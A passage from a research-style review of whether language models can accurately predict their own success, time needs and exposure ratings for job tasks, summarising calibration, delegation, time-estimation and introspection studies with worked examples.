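Researchers had the correct answers to this test, so they could measure the error the models share. The five older models' confidence figures lie within 9 points of one another and average 93%, but the models' average accuracy was 59%, so averaging the confidence figures would leave an error of 34 points. Rerunning the models wouldn't help either, because Sun and colleagues got nearly identical answers and confidence when they repeated the test five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

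The comparison with exposure ratings has two limits. Each model in the table estimated its own success, whereas a panel of exposure raters is supposed to rate a single target. The raters would share the models' error only if they overestimated that target to a similar degree. The size of the overestimates also depends on the questions. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance on these yes-or-no questions, which suggests that some of them misled models into confident wrong answers. However, people who answered a sample of the questions got 66% right and estimated 70%, so the questions did not make everyone overconfident.

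Within a single model, confidence was of some use in predicting accuracy. When GPT-4o's confidence fell by 10 points, its accuracy fell by about 26, so its confidence fell much less than it should have. Xu and colleagues found that telling models to answer as an expert or as a layman changed their confidence but not their accuracy.

### Underestimates on easy tasks

Models sometimes underestimate themselves. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where they got only 59% right, but every model except the smallest was underconfident on the easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions.

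Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Noise alone can produce it, without any vanity or modesty. If confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does as difficulty changes, so it is too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones.

Michael and colleagues built a test to isolate the effect. They gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and state its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability that any guess falls within each range, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing anything else.

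| Margin allowed | Average confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the two rows, the true probability of success rises by 82 points, but the models' confidence rises by only 46. If the relationship is linear, models would overstate their chances on tasks they complete less than about 66% of the time and understate them on easier tasks.

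That crossing point won't be the same everywhere. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the easier command-line tasks. The line implies slight underconfidence at that success rate, but the model was overconfident by 13 points. Suvarna and colleagues still found that overconfidence grew with difficulty. On the harder of the two benchmarks, all three models' success rates fell by more than their forecasts did, so overconfidence rose by 2 or 3 points.

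Reasoning models were much less prone to the effect in the life-expectancy test. Their confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident overall, at 49.8% against a true 54.0%. The reasoning models' advantage seems to conflict with the findings of Barkan and colleagues, who saw no such advantage on software tasks. The likely reason is that a model can calculate the odds of a death within 20 years from figures it has learned, but has no such figures for its own success at repairing code.

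At least one ordinary chatbot has also estimated its own accuracy well. In the 2023–24 season, Cash and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 predict American football games each week and then estimate how many it had got right. It estimated 67.1% and got 66.4%. Google's Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%. Each chatbot gave estimates for only nine or ten weeks, so luck could have affected these results.

Whether a model is overconfident therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model. If exposure ratings follow the hard-easy pattern, they will be too high for work that language models do badly and too low for work they do well. The ratings could still rank tasks correctly, but jobs would look more alike in exposure than they are. Whether average exposure was too high would depend on the mix of tasks in O\*NET. As models improve and more tasks become easy for them, a rater with the same pattern of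 errors would shift from overstating exposure toward understating it.

### A 2026 model chooses its own problems

On very hard problems, a recent model predicted its own success badly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and to give a probability for each. The model made its list and predictions on August 12, 2026, and worked on the problems until September 1. The researchers dropped 13 of the problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was defective.

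| Stated chance | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model settled nine of the remaining 87 conjectures (10.3%), with proofs or counterexamples that a computer checked. It had given an average forecast of 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, so it was overconfident by 51 percentage points. Forecasting 50% for every conjecture would have given a smaller average squared error.

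The ranking was still useful. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model settled 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time could use the ranking to choose which problems to try first, but the percentages themselves were unreliable.

Part of the 51 points comes from letting the model choose the problems. If its estimates were right on average over all open problems, but too high for some and too low for others, the problems with the highest estimates would mostly be ones where it had overestimated its chances. The model would then look overconfident on those problems without being overconfident in general. Khaitan and colleagues note that they can't see how it behaves when its estimates are below 50%. The same bias can affect exposure scores. Even if a rater's errors balance out over all 19,265 tasks, the tasks it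 rates as most exposed will tend to be ones it has overrated, so a study of only the "most exposed" jobs will include those overestimates.

### Opting out and delegating

Asking a model for its percentage chance of success tests its self-report, and a model can learn to produce plausible percentages from text. Some researchers have therefore adapted methods from studies of animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a test they expect to fail.

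Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice trivia questions and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer as a measure of confidence. They then asked the same questions with an added option to abstain. Models including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 abstained mostly on questions where their initial confidence had been low. That initial confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject matter did.

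To show that confidence caused the choice, the researchers changed Gemma 3's confidence directly. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added that difference to its activity while it answered new ones. The model abstained less when pushed toward high confidence and more when pushed toward low confidence. So at least this model has an internal signal that works like confidence and influences whether it answers. But the signal comes from reading a specific question with the possible answers listed, and a model rating job exposure is given no such question.

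Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, made the test harder with a delegation game. The model first received a teammate's results on 50 questions. For each new question, it then chose whether to answer or pass the question to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team. A model that can predict which questions it would get wrong should pass exactly those to the teammate.

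A model could also predict its own success by noticing which questions look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore removed the influence of visible features such as length and topic, then measured how closely a model's decision to answer matched its earlier success on the same question. The best result across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. A more sensitive version of the measure, based on the probabilities the model had given to each possible answer, reached almost 0.5. Newer models tended to do better, though the study included none from after August 2025.

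A question's visible features often affected delegation as much as the model's own confidence did, and they often misled the model. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with a numerical answer, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models were too reluctant to delegate in all but one test. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a higher team score than the better of the two players would have alone, and it did so on two sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 points.

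In Ackerman's other game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to give a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Skill at this game did not correlate with skill at delegation. Self-knowledge may therefore be several separate abilities, and a good result on one test may not carry over to rating tasks.

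An exposure rater has to rely almost entirely on visible features. It has no refill request to read, so it can't get the kind of signal that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3. It can only judge whether "authorize drug refills" sounds like something a language model does well. If it makes the mistakes that Ackerman's models made with numerical questions, both its ranking of tasks and the overall level of its ratings will be less accurate.

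### From a question to a kind of task

Nearly all these experiments asked models about single problems, while an exposure rating covers a whole kind of work. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) includes the closest test of such a rating. Models rated their own skill from a description of the task, then estimated the probability of an outcome for many individual cases. Their ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of their performance.

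General expertise in a subject didn't explain the results either. A model could predict one outcome well and another badly from the same data about the same people. This is a problem for a rater that reasons from the subject of a task, for instance by rating all accounting tasks highly because language models are good at accounting. The models' answers on individual cases were more informative, because they were more accurate where they gave more extreme probabilities.

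Changing the wording of the question might improve models' predictions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that their ratings of how much effort a task would take, or how able they were to do it, predicted correct answers better than their ratings of confidence, especially on harder tasks. Exposure rubrics already include a question about time, which is closer to effort than to confidence, so they may produce better rankings than the confidence experiments suggest. Nobody seems to have tested this on work tasks.

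A researcher could also give the model twenty real drug refill requests, one per prompt, instead of a one-line description of the task. The researcher would remove the patients' details and ask the model for its chance of handling each request correctly. The average forecast would probably still be too high, but the researcher could find out by how much by having the model process the same requests.

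## From predicted success to a rating of real work

Having a model process real refill requests would show the error in its forecasts of success, but not in its exposure ratings. A model that overestimates its success by 20 points may overstate the share of exposed tasks by much more, or not at all.

A forecast predicts whether the model's answer will be right, while an exposure rating estimates whether a model would save a worker time. The worker checks the model's draft and fixes it if necessary, so a model can fail fairly often and still be useful. The worker may also be using a better system than the model that gave the rating.

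The details missing from a one-line description affect how well models do the work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of real work requests written by professionals in 44 occupations. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. An O\*NET line gives even less context, so the rater has to guess how clear the worker's request would be.

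### How often a model must succeed to halve the time

A simplified workflow shows how success and time saved are related. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a task takes time *T* without AI. With AI, the worker gets a draft almost at once and spends time *r* checking it. With probability *p* the draft is good and the work is finished. Otherwise the worker throws it away and does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

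*r* + (1 − *p*)*T*

This is at most half of *T* only if

*p* ≥ 1/2 + *r*/*T*

To halve the time a task takes, the model has to succeed at least 70% of the time if checking takes a fifth as long as the task, and every time if checking takes half as long. If checking takes any longer, even a perfect model can't halve the time.

Suppose a rater knows this rule and the checking time but adds 0.2 to every probability of success, up to a maximum of 1. The effect on the share of exposed tasks depends on where the true probabilities lie.

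| True probabilities of success | Tasks that reach 0.7 | Tasks the rater puts at 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 30% | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to just under 0.7 | 0% | 100% |
| Spread evenly from 0.7 to 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Half below 0.2, half above 0.8 | 50% | 50% |

The same overestimate of 0.2 adds 20 percentage points to the exposed share when the probabilities are evenly spread, and 100 points when they are all just below the bar. It has no effect when every probability is either above the bar or more than 0.2 below it. Underestimates affect tasks just above the bar. A rater who subtracted 0.2 from probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9 would call almost none of those tasks exposed.

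Forgetting about checking has the same effect here as overconfidence. A rater who forgets it uses a bar of 0.5 instead of 0.7 and, if the probabilities are evenly spread, also passes 50% of tasks. Nobody could tell from the ratings which mistake the rater had made. A rater who made both mistakes would pass 70% of tasks instead of the correct 30%.

The two mistakes probably go together, because a draft that seems sure to be right seems to need little checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) found this pattern in an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt put the error rate at 3%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment used a single model whose prompt stated the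 cost of checking and of errors, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

People can also work faster with AI but less accurately. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. This 30% time saving should not count under an exposure rubric that requires equal quality, but a rater who imagines a worker glancing at the draft and sending it off will count it.

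A one-line description also omits differences between cases. Suppose AI succeeds on 95% of routine refill requests, which are 70% of the total, and on none of the rest. Its average success rate is 66.5%, just below the bar. A pharmacist who tried AI on every request would need 53.5% of the original time. One who recognized the requests AI would always fail on and did them by hand would need 47.5%. So whether the task is exposed can depend on how well the worker can tell which cases to give to the AI, and the task description doesn't include that information.

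Nobody has measured how the probabilities of success are spread across O\*NET tasks, so it is unclear which row of the table is closest to reality. Testing a model several times on each task would give only a rough answer. In a simulation by Lijo, every task had a true success rate of 80%, and a model made ten attempts at each. It still succeeded in at least nine attempts on about 38% of the tasks by luck. In another of his examples, the true rates varied around an average of 80%, and 22.5% of tasks had a true rate of at least 90%. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, ten attempts at each would show only that this share was between 8% and 41%.

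### Redoing the work or repairing it

Patwardhan and colleagues apply the same formula to real work, adding the time the model takes to produce a draft. On 220 tasks from their benchmark, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce its draft. For tasks with these averages, the success rate needed to halve the time is 1/2 + (109 + 4.5)/404, or about 78%.

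Experts comparing unlabeled work preferred GPT-5's version to the human one 39% of the time. If an expert used GPT-5's version in those cases and redid the rest, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast as without AI, even though GPT-5 alone is 90 times as fast as the expert. With GPT-4o, whose version experts preferred 12.5% of the time, the expert would be slower than without AI.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a failed draft is worthless, so Lijo gives a range instead. If failed drafts take no time to fix, the same figures give a speedup of 3.56, which puts the true value between 1.12 and 3.56. A speedup of 2 would require repairing a failed draft in at most about 36% of the time needed to do the task from scratch.

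The label depends just as much on what counts as a failure. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's work that had lost its comparison. The experts most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic." If an expert redid only that 29%, the work would go about 2.2 times as fast, enough to count as exposed. The Eloundou rubric requires equal quality, which supports the stricter reading that all work that lost its comparison failed. But a rater given GPT-5's exact success rate could still choose either label, depending on what quality it judged a worker would accept.

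### Forecasts about longer software tasks

A typical task in the benchmark takes most of a working day, while most of the self-prediction tests described so far used short questions or programs. Kaddour and colleagues used harder software tasks than Barkan and colleagues did. They took 100 programming problems from SWE-bench Pro, a set whose solutions change about 107 lines of code across four files on average. One agent (a model that can use tools such as a file browser) tried to solve each problem, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success.

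When the second agent made its estimate before the attempt, it could read the project's files but not run or change any code. When it made its estimate afterwards, it reviewed the finished solution, using either a standard prompt that asked whether the solution was correct or one that told it to look for bugs first. The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in parentheses. Some of the averages are the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

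| Model | Actual success | Before the attempt | Standard review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate was far too high. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the attempt were so close to 100% that they hardly distinguished one task from another. If tasks counted as exposed when such forecasts reached 70%, the exposed share would be overstated at least threefold. With a success rate of 22%, at most 31% of the tasks can have a true chance of success of 70% or more, since 0.31 × 0.7 is about 0.22. Yet for the forecasts to average 99%, at least 95% of the tasks must have received one above 70%.

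For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the attempt than for those made in a standard review. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is individually statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one example, the agent initially put the chance of success at 45% because the right setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy solution, the reviewing agent put it at 82%, but the solution failed.

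This is mildly encouraging for exposure ratings, since a rater never sees a finished solution that could mislead it. But the forecasting agent's AUROC was at most 0.64, even though it could study the whole project before answering, which an exposure rater can't do.

The bug-finding prompt gave the best calibration of the three methods, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for successes and failures. A simple statistical correction of the standard estimates improved calibration much more, but it requires knowing the outcomes. For the other two models, the prompt lowered estimates more on tasks that failed, but the difference could be due to chance. Asking an exposure rater to look for obstacles might lower the ratings without improving the ranking of tasks, as happened when Mouchel and colleagues added context.

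The three models also shared their mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues treated an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Before the attempts, all three models gave the same verdict on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared verdicts were correct. A panel of exposure raters would look more reliable under the first prompt, but its agreement would be weaker evidence that the ratings were correct.

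When the second agent read the record of an unfinished attempt, its confidence usually fell as the attempt went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was 10 points below its success rate. Confidence fell for successful attempts as well as failed ones, so it was of little use for spotting failures. In long web searches, by contrast, *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average confidence of 77% at the halfway point and a success rate of 31%. So the same model can overstate or understate its chances on the same task, depending on when someone asks.

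### Tasks that combine several skills

Many O\*NET tasks join two activities with an "and." The drug-refill task, for example, covers authorizing refills and giving pharmacies information. If a model has an 80% chance of doing each correctly and the outcomes are independent, it will do both correctly 64% of the time. Each part alone would meet the 70% threshold, but the whole task would not. A rater who judges the task by its more familiar half will rate it too high.

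*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models allow for this. The benchmark covers 16 models and about 250,000 test instances. One experiment used 112 tasks that each combined two of eight skill areas, such as arithmetic and social reasoning. Before each task, the model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it would answer correctly. It could not see its earlier results.

Wang's measure, the compositional calibration error, compares the miss on the combined task with the miss on one of its skills:

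error = average of ( |predicted − actual| on both skills − |predicted − actual| on the main skill alone )

Suppose a model predicts 80% success on combined tasks and achieves 40%, an error of 40 points. On arithmetic alone, it predicts 70% and achieves 60%, an error of 10 points. The difference between the errors is 30 points, or 0.30. A positive difference means the model predicts its success less accurately on combined tasks than on the single skill. In Wang's experiment, the models' differences ranged from 0.434 to 0.758.

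Those values probably make the failure look worse than it is. If a model attempts a task once, its actual score is 0 or 1. A model that predicts a 50% chance of success on every task and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but each prediction is still off by 0.5. Comparing averages avoids this problem. Every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy on the combined tasks was below 54%, so every model was overconfident by at least 19 points.

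The error also varied with the combination of skills, averaging 0.728 for tasks that mixed language and social skills and 0.249 for tasks that mixed arithmetic and logic. If exposure ratings had the same pattern, they would be less accurate for jobs that consist of writing to people than for jobs that consist of calculation, which could change the ranking of jobs as well as the overall level of the ratings. However, each pair of skills had only four tasks, and every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro was open, several of them small.

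Putting a rater's own test results in its prompt may not correct its ratings. In another of Wang's experiments, models worked on two-part tasks and could answer each part themselves or pass it on. On skills they were weak at, they attempted the work and failed 60.0% of the time without seeing their own scores and 60.5% of the time after seeing them. A fixed rule that overrode their choices lowered this rate to 14.3%, partly because it took weak-skill work away from them. Choosing whether to answer is different from rating a task, but the result is a reason to test this remedy before relying on it.

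### Estimates of how long work takes

Even if a model could accurately predict its chance of success on every task, it would also have to estimate how long the work takes people, how long checking takes and how long the AI takes. Exposure depends only on the ratios between these times, so doubling every estimate doesn't change the rating, but overestimating only the time without AI makes the savings look larger than they are.

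Models are poor at estimating their own speed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was six times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. They gave times that would suit a person, since their training text describes how long people take and they cannot observe a clock while writing. Two smaller open models gave estimates that were closer on average but almost unrelated to the actual times. On longer tasks that used software tools, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

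Overestimating the AI's time sixfold could decide the rating of a short task, though for a seven-hour task it hardly matters whether the rater thinks a draft takes 5 minutes or 30. If a refill request takes a pharmacist four minutes and the AI 20 seconds, a sixfold overestimate makes the AI's part two minutes. That uses up the allowance before any checking, so the rater would call the task unexposed. This error would make exposure look too low for quick, routine work. Nobody seems to have tested whether exposure raters make this error, and the raters may instead assume that AI is instant.

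Models do better at estimating how long people take, though their estimates vary too little from task to task. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate times from task descriptions and some reference times. On computer security challenges, both models got the order of tasks roughly right but overestimated the times. On repairs to software projects, their estimates fell in a narrow range and barely differed between long jobs and very long ones. Liu and colleagues got better estimates by ignoring the descriptions and using data on which AI systems succeeded and failed at each task. For the security challenges, 92% of those estimates were between half and twice the recorded human time.

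Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) includes a larger test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the titles and descriptions of 1,000 work tickets from open software projects and estimated how long each job took. Its ranking correlated with the recorded times at 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, which is a good result for a model that had never seen the code. The developers were better at judging the size of the differences between jobs, with a correlation of 0.67 on a logarithmic scale against Claude's 0.46. Claude overestimated short jobs, underestimated long ones and overestimated more often overall. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt barely helped.

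If exposure raters make the same errors, they will overestimate the time AI can save on short tasks and underestimate it on long ones. For short tasks, this would raise the ratings, whereas overestimating the AI's own time would lower them.

A model may make better estimates when it sees the finished work. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tried this in its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). GPT-5 read summaries of METR staff's sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent. From these summaries, which included the code produced, it estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Its estimates correlated with people's at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale and were typically within a factor of two or three, though most were too long.

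The 0.83 can't be compared directly with Claude's 0.46, because METR had only 34 human figures, and those were estimates rather than recorded times. People can also be badly wrong about this. According to Lijo, developers in an earlier METR experiment were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

### What the estimated savings leave out

Anthropic used Claude's estimates to measure how much time Claude saves. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated both how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that the average time saving was about 80%. The estimated saving ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

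These figures are also self-ratings, but they rest on more evidence than an exposure score because the chat includes what the user asked for and what Claude wrote. However, Claude estimated the time the task would take both with and without AI, and the ticket test checked only how well it estimates the time without AI. The chat also doesn't show what the user does afterward. Anthropic says its figures leave out the extra time people spend checking and finishing the work, so they may overstate the savings.

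A typical task in this sample might still count as exposed. A saving of 80% on 90 minutes leaves 18 minutes of work with AI, so the user could spend another 27 minutes on checks and corrections before exceeding half the original time. But if Claude had overestimated the time without AI by a factor of two, that allowance would shrink to four and a half minutes. Either error alone might not change the rating, but the two together easily could.

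People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR estimated that its staff completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code, but treats these figures as loose upper limits on the real gain. For one person, about 47% of the estimated working time in the sample went to tasks that nobody would have done without AI. Such work can still count as exposed, because exposure depends on how much AI speeds up a task, not on whether the task was worth doing. A high exposure score therefore doesn't imply an equally large gain in productivity.

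Both studies cover only tasks that people chose to bring to an AI system, but exposure raters must also score tasks that nobody brings. In its economy-wide calculation, Anthropic assigned zero savings to tasks absent from its sample. It also had Claude estimate how workers divide their week among tasks. Exposure scores for whole jobs need similar estimates to weight each task, and the ticket test doesn't show whether a model can make them accurately.

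Anthropic later roughly halved its productivity estimate when it took failures into account, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. About 60% of requests sent through Claude's programming interface succeeded when the task would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% when it would take more than five hours. If a person has to do the whole task after a failure, a 60% success rate halves the time only if checking takes no more than a tenth as long as the task, and a 45% rate can't halve it even if checking takes no time.

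Anthropic estimated that Claude's success rate in the chat app, where users can correct it as they go, would not fall below 50% until tasks reached about 19 hours. Two raters who know how often Claude succeeds can therefore still disagree about a long task if one imagines a worker who sends a single request and starts over if it fails, while the other imagines a worker who keeps correcting the draft.

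## Whether judging oneself differs from judging another model

Two raters can imagine the same worker and workflow and still disagree because one of them is rating itself. Suppose Claude and GPT-5 both estimate how much time Claude would save a pharmacist on refill requests. Claude might know things about its own abilities that GPT-5 doesn't, or it might favor itself. It might also rate itself the way it would rate any language model, based on what it has read about them.

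If a model has information about its own abilities that other models lack, its self-ratings should be more accurate than another model's ratings of it, and each model would be the best rater of itself. If models are biased in their own favor, self-ratings should be higher but no more accurate, and a researcher could fix the problem by using another model as the rater. If self-ratings reflect only general ideas about AI from the training text, another model would make much the same mistakes, because it was trained on much the same text.

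Most tests of self-prediction can't show whether a model overestimates itself in particular or language models in general. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that models overestimate their success at programming, but each model forecast only its own results. It might have overestimated another model's success just as much.

Researchers can separate them by having every model rate every model, including itself. In this invented example, two models rate themselves and each other.

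| Rater | Average exposure, model A as target | Average exposure, model B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each rating is a sum:

rating = standing of the target + generosity of the rater + self-bonus (only if the rater is the target)

Both raters give A 0.50 because B's greater generosity offsets the bonus A gives itself. The self-bonus is the average of the two self-ratings minus the average of the other two ratings, or 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. The table is consistent with A meriting a rating 0.05 higher than B, B being 0.05 more generous as a rater, and each model adding 0.05 when it rates itself.

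Researchers could calculate this bonus without knowing the true exposure of any task, but they would need to know it to interpret the bonus. A model's higher rating of itself may reflect real strengths that other raters overlook.

### Predicting another model's scores

Language models can predict other models' test results moderately well. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published benchmark scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each with a description of the test. They removed dataset names and all results from the descriptions, then had other models predict each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

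| Predictor | Average error, 2023–24 results | Average error, 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.7 points (*r* = 0.69) | 14.8 points (*r* = 0.62) |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 points (*r* = 0.40) | 19.6 points (*r* = 0.41) |
| Guessing the average score every time | 21.4 points | 23.0 points |

GPT-5's predictions probably didn't come only from memorized published results. Its error was almost the same for the 2025 papers, which appeared after its knowledge cutoff, and was 15.0 points on 79 results that it predicted soon after their release.

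An average error of 15 points is still large, and it doesn't show whether GPT-5's predictions were too high or too low overall. GPT-5 was better at ranking tests. When Park and colleagues compared subsets of the same dataset under matching conditions, GPT-5 picked the one with the higher score far more often than chance. Its average error was only 4 or 5 points smaller than Qwen3-32B's, but it ordered nearly 20 percentage points more of the pairs correctly. A rater can therefore be much better at ranking than the average error in its predicted scores suggests.

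People found the task hard too. Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning made 20 predictions each and were off by 19.6 points on average, while always guessing the average score would have been off by 21.7. GPT-5 had a smaller error on the same items, but seven students are too few to represent human experts.

Park and colleagues also examined 100 of the largest errors. In 34, the predictor stayed too close to the score that random guessing would produce. This mistake has no obvious equivalent for job tasks, which don't come with answer options. In 32, the predictor underestimated how errors build up over several steps. An exposure rater that did the same would rate work with many steps as more exposed than it is.

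GPT-5 had two advantages over a typical exposure rater. The descriptions covered the data, the scoring and the prompting method, far more than an O\*NET line provides. The targets were also older models that people had written about before GPT-5's cutoff. GPT-5 never predicted its own scores in this study, so the results show how well it judges two older, related models but not whether it would judge itself differently.

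### How much a model's name helps

The predictor in Park and colleagues' test had no scores from similar models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gave GPT-5.5 such scores. For each missing score, they found the five models whose other results were most like the target's and put those models' scores in the prompt. One version of the prompt named the models and benchmarks, and the other used anonymous labels.

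GPT-5.5's median error was 3.50 points with the names and 4.70 without them. A statistical method that fills gaps in the table of scores had a median error of 4.63, about the same as GPT-5.5 without the names. These errors aren't comparable with GPT-5's 15 points because they are medians and the prompts included real scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the gain from naming the models to GPT-5.5's training data, which included the models' reputations and perhaps the scores themselves. An exposure prompt that names its target could draw on the same knowledge. This would probably help with a well-known older model, but if the target was released after the rater's training cutoff, its name might only evoke its predecessor's reputation.

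Their table of scores also suggests a limit on how much inside knowledge could add. Among models that had taken the same benchmarks, two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores, and the more important number tracked general capability. An outsider given those two numbers would have most of the information in a model's benchmark results. Job tasks might vary in more ways than benchmarks do, but nobody has compiled a similar table for job tasks.

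### Inside knowledge of short answers

The best evidence that models have inside knowledge of themselves comes from questions with very short answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their answer to a prompt would be, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so they couldn't draft the response and inspect it.

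Before being trained to predict their own behavior, models did about as well as always guessing the most common response. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained a second model on the same kind of examples from the first. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a general difference in ability can't explain the advantage.

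In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude, without telling it about the change. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. So its predictions did not come only from facts memorized in the earlier training.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model partly computes the answer it would give and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method failed for properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a movie review the model would write. It would also make the method nearly useless for exposure ratings, because a model can't work through a day of refill requests in the moment before it picks a label.

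The advantage also disappeared for a more complex behavior. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would abandon an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting whether Llama would.

Later studies had conflicting results on how far the finding extends. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that models predicted their own outputs better than other models did, even without special training (*p* = 0.021). The tasks included naming a particular word in an upcoming answer and predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about their own and each other's behavior, and found no consistent advantage for the model describing itself.

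*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another because the two models differ, not because it introspects. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reexamined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own internal states. Simple classifiers given only the words of the input did as well as the models, so the reports did not require access to those states.

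Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's models may have had access to information that outsiders lacked, but they also want evidence that a model represents its own states as such. This dispute matters little for exposure ratings, because a rater with private information about what it can do would be useful whether or not anyone called the process introspection.

### Predicting which answers will be right

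Predicting whether a model will answer correctly is closer to rating exposure than predicting the second character of its answer is. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers would be correct on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic and professional subjects. The predictor saw the question but not the answer. The table gives the share of correct predictions, with the AUROC in parentheses.

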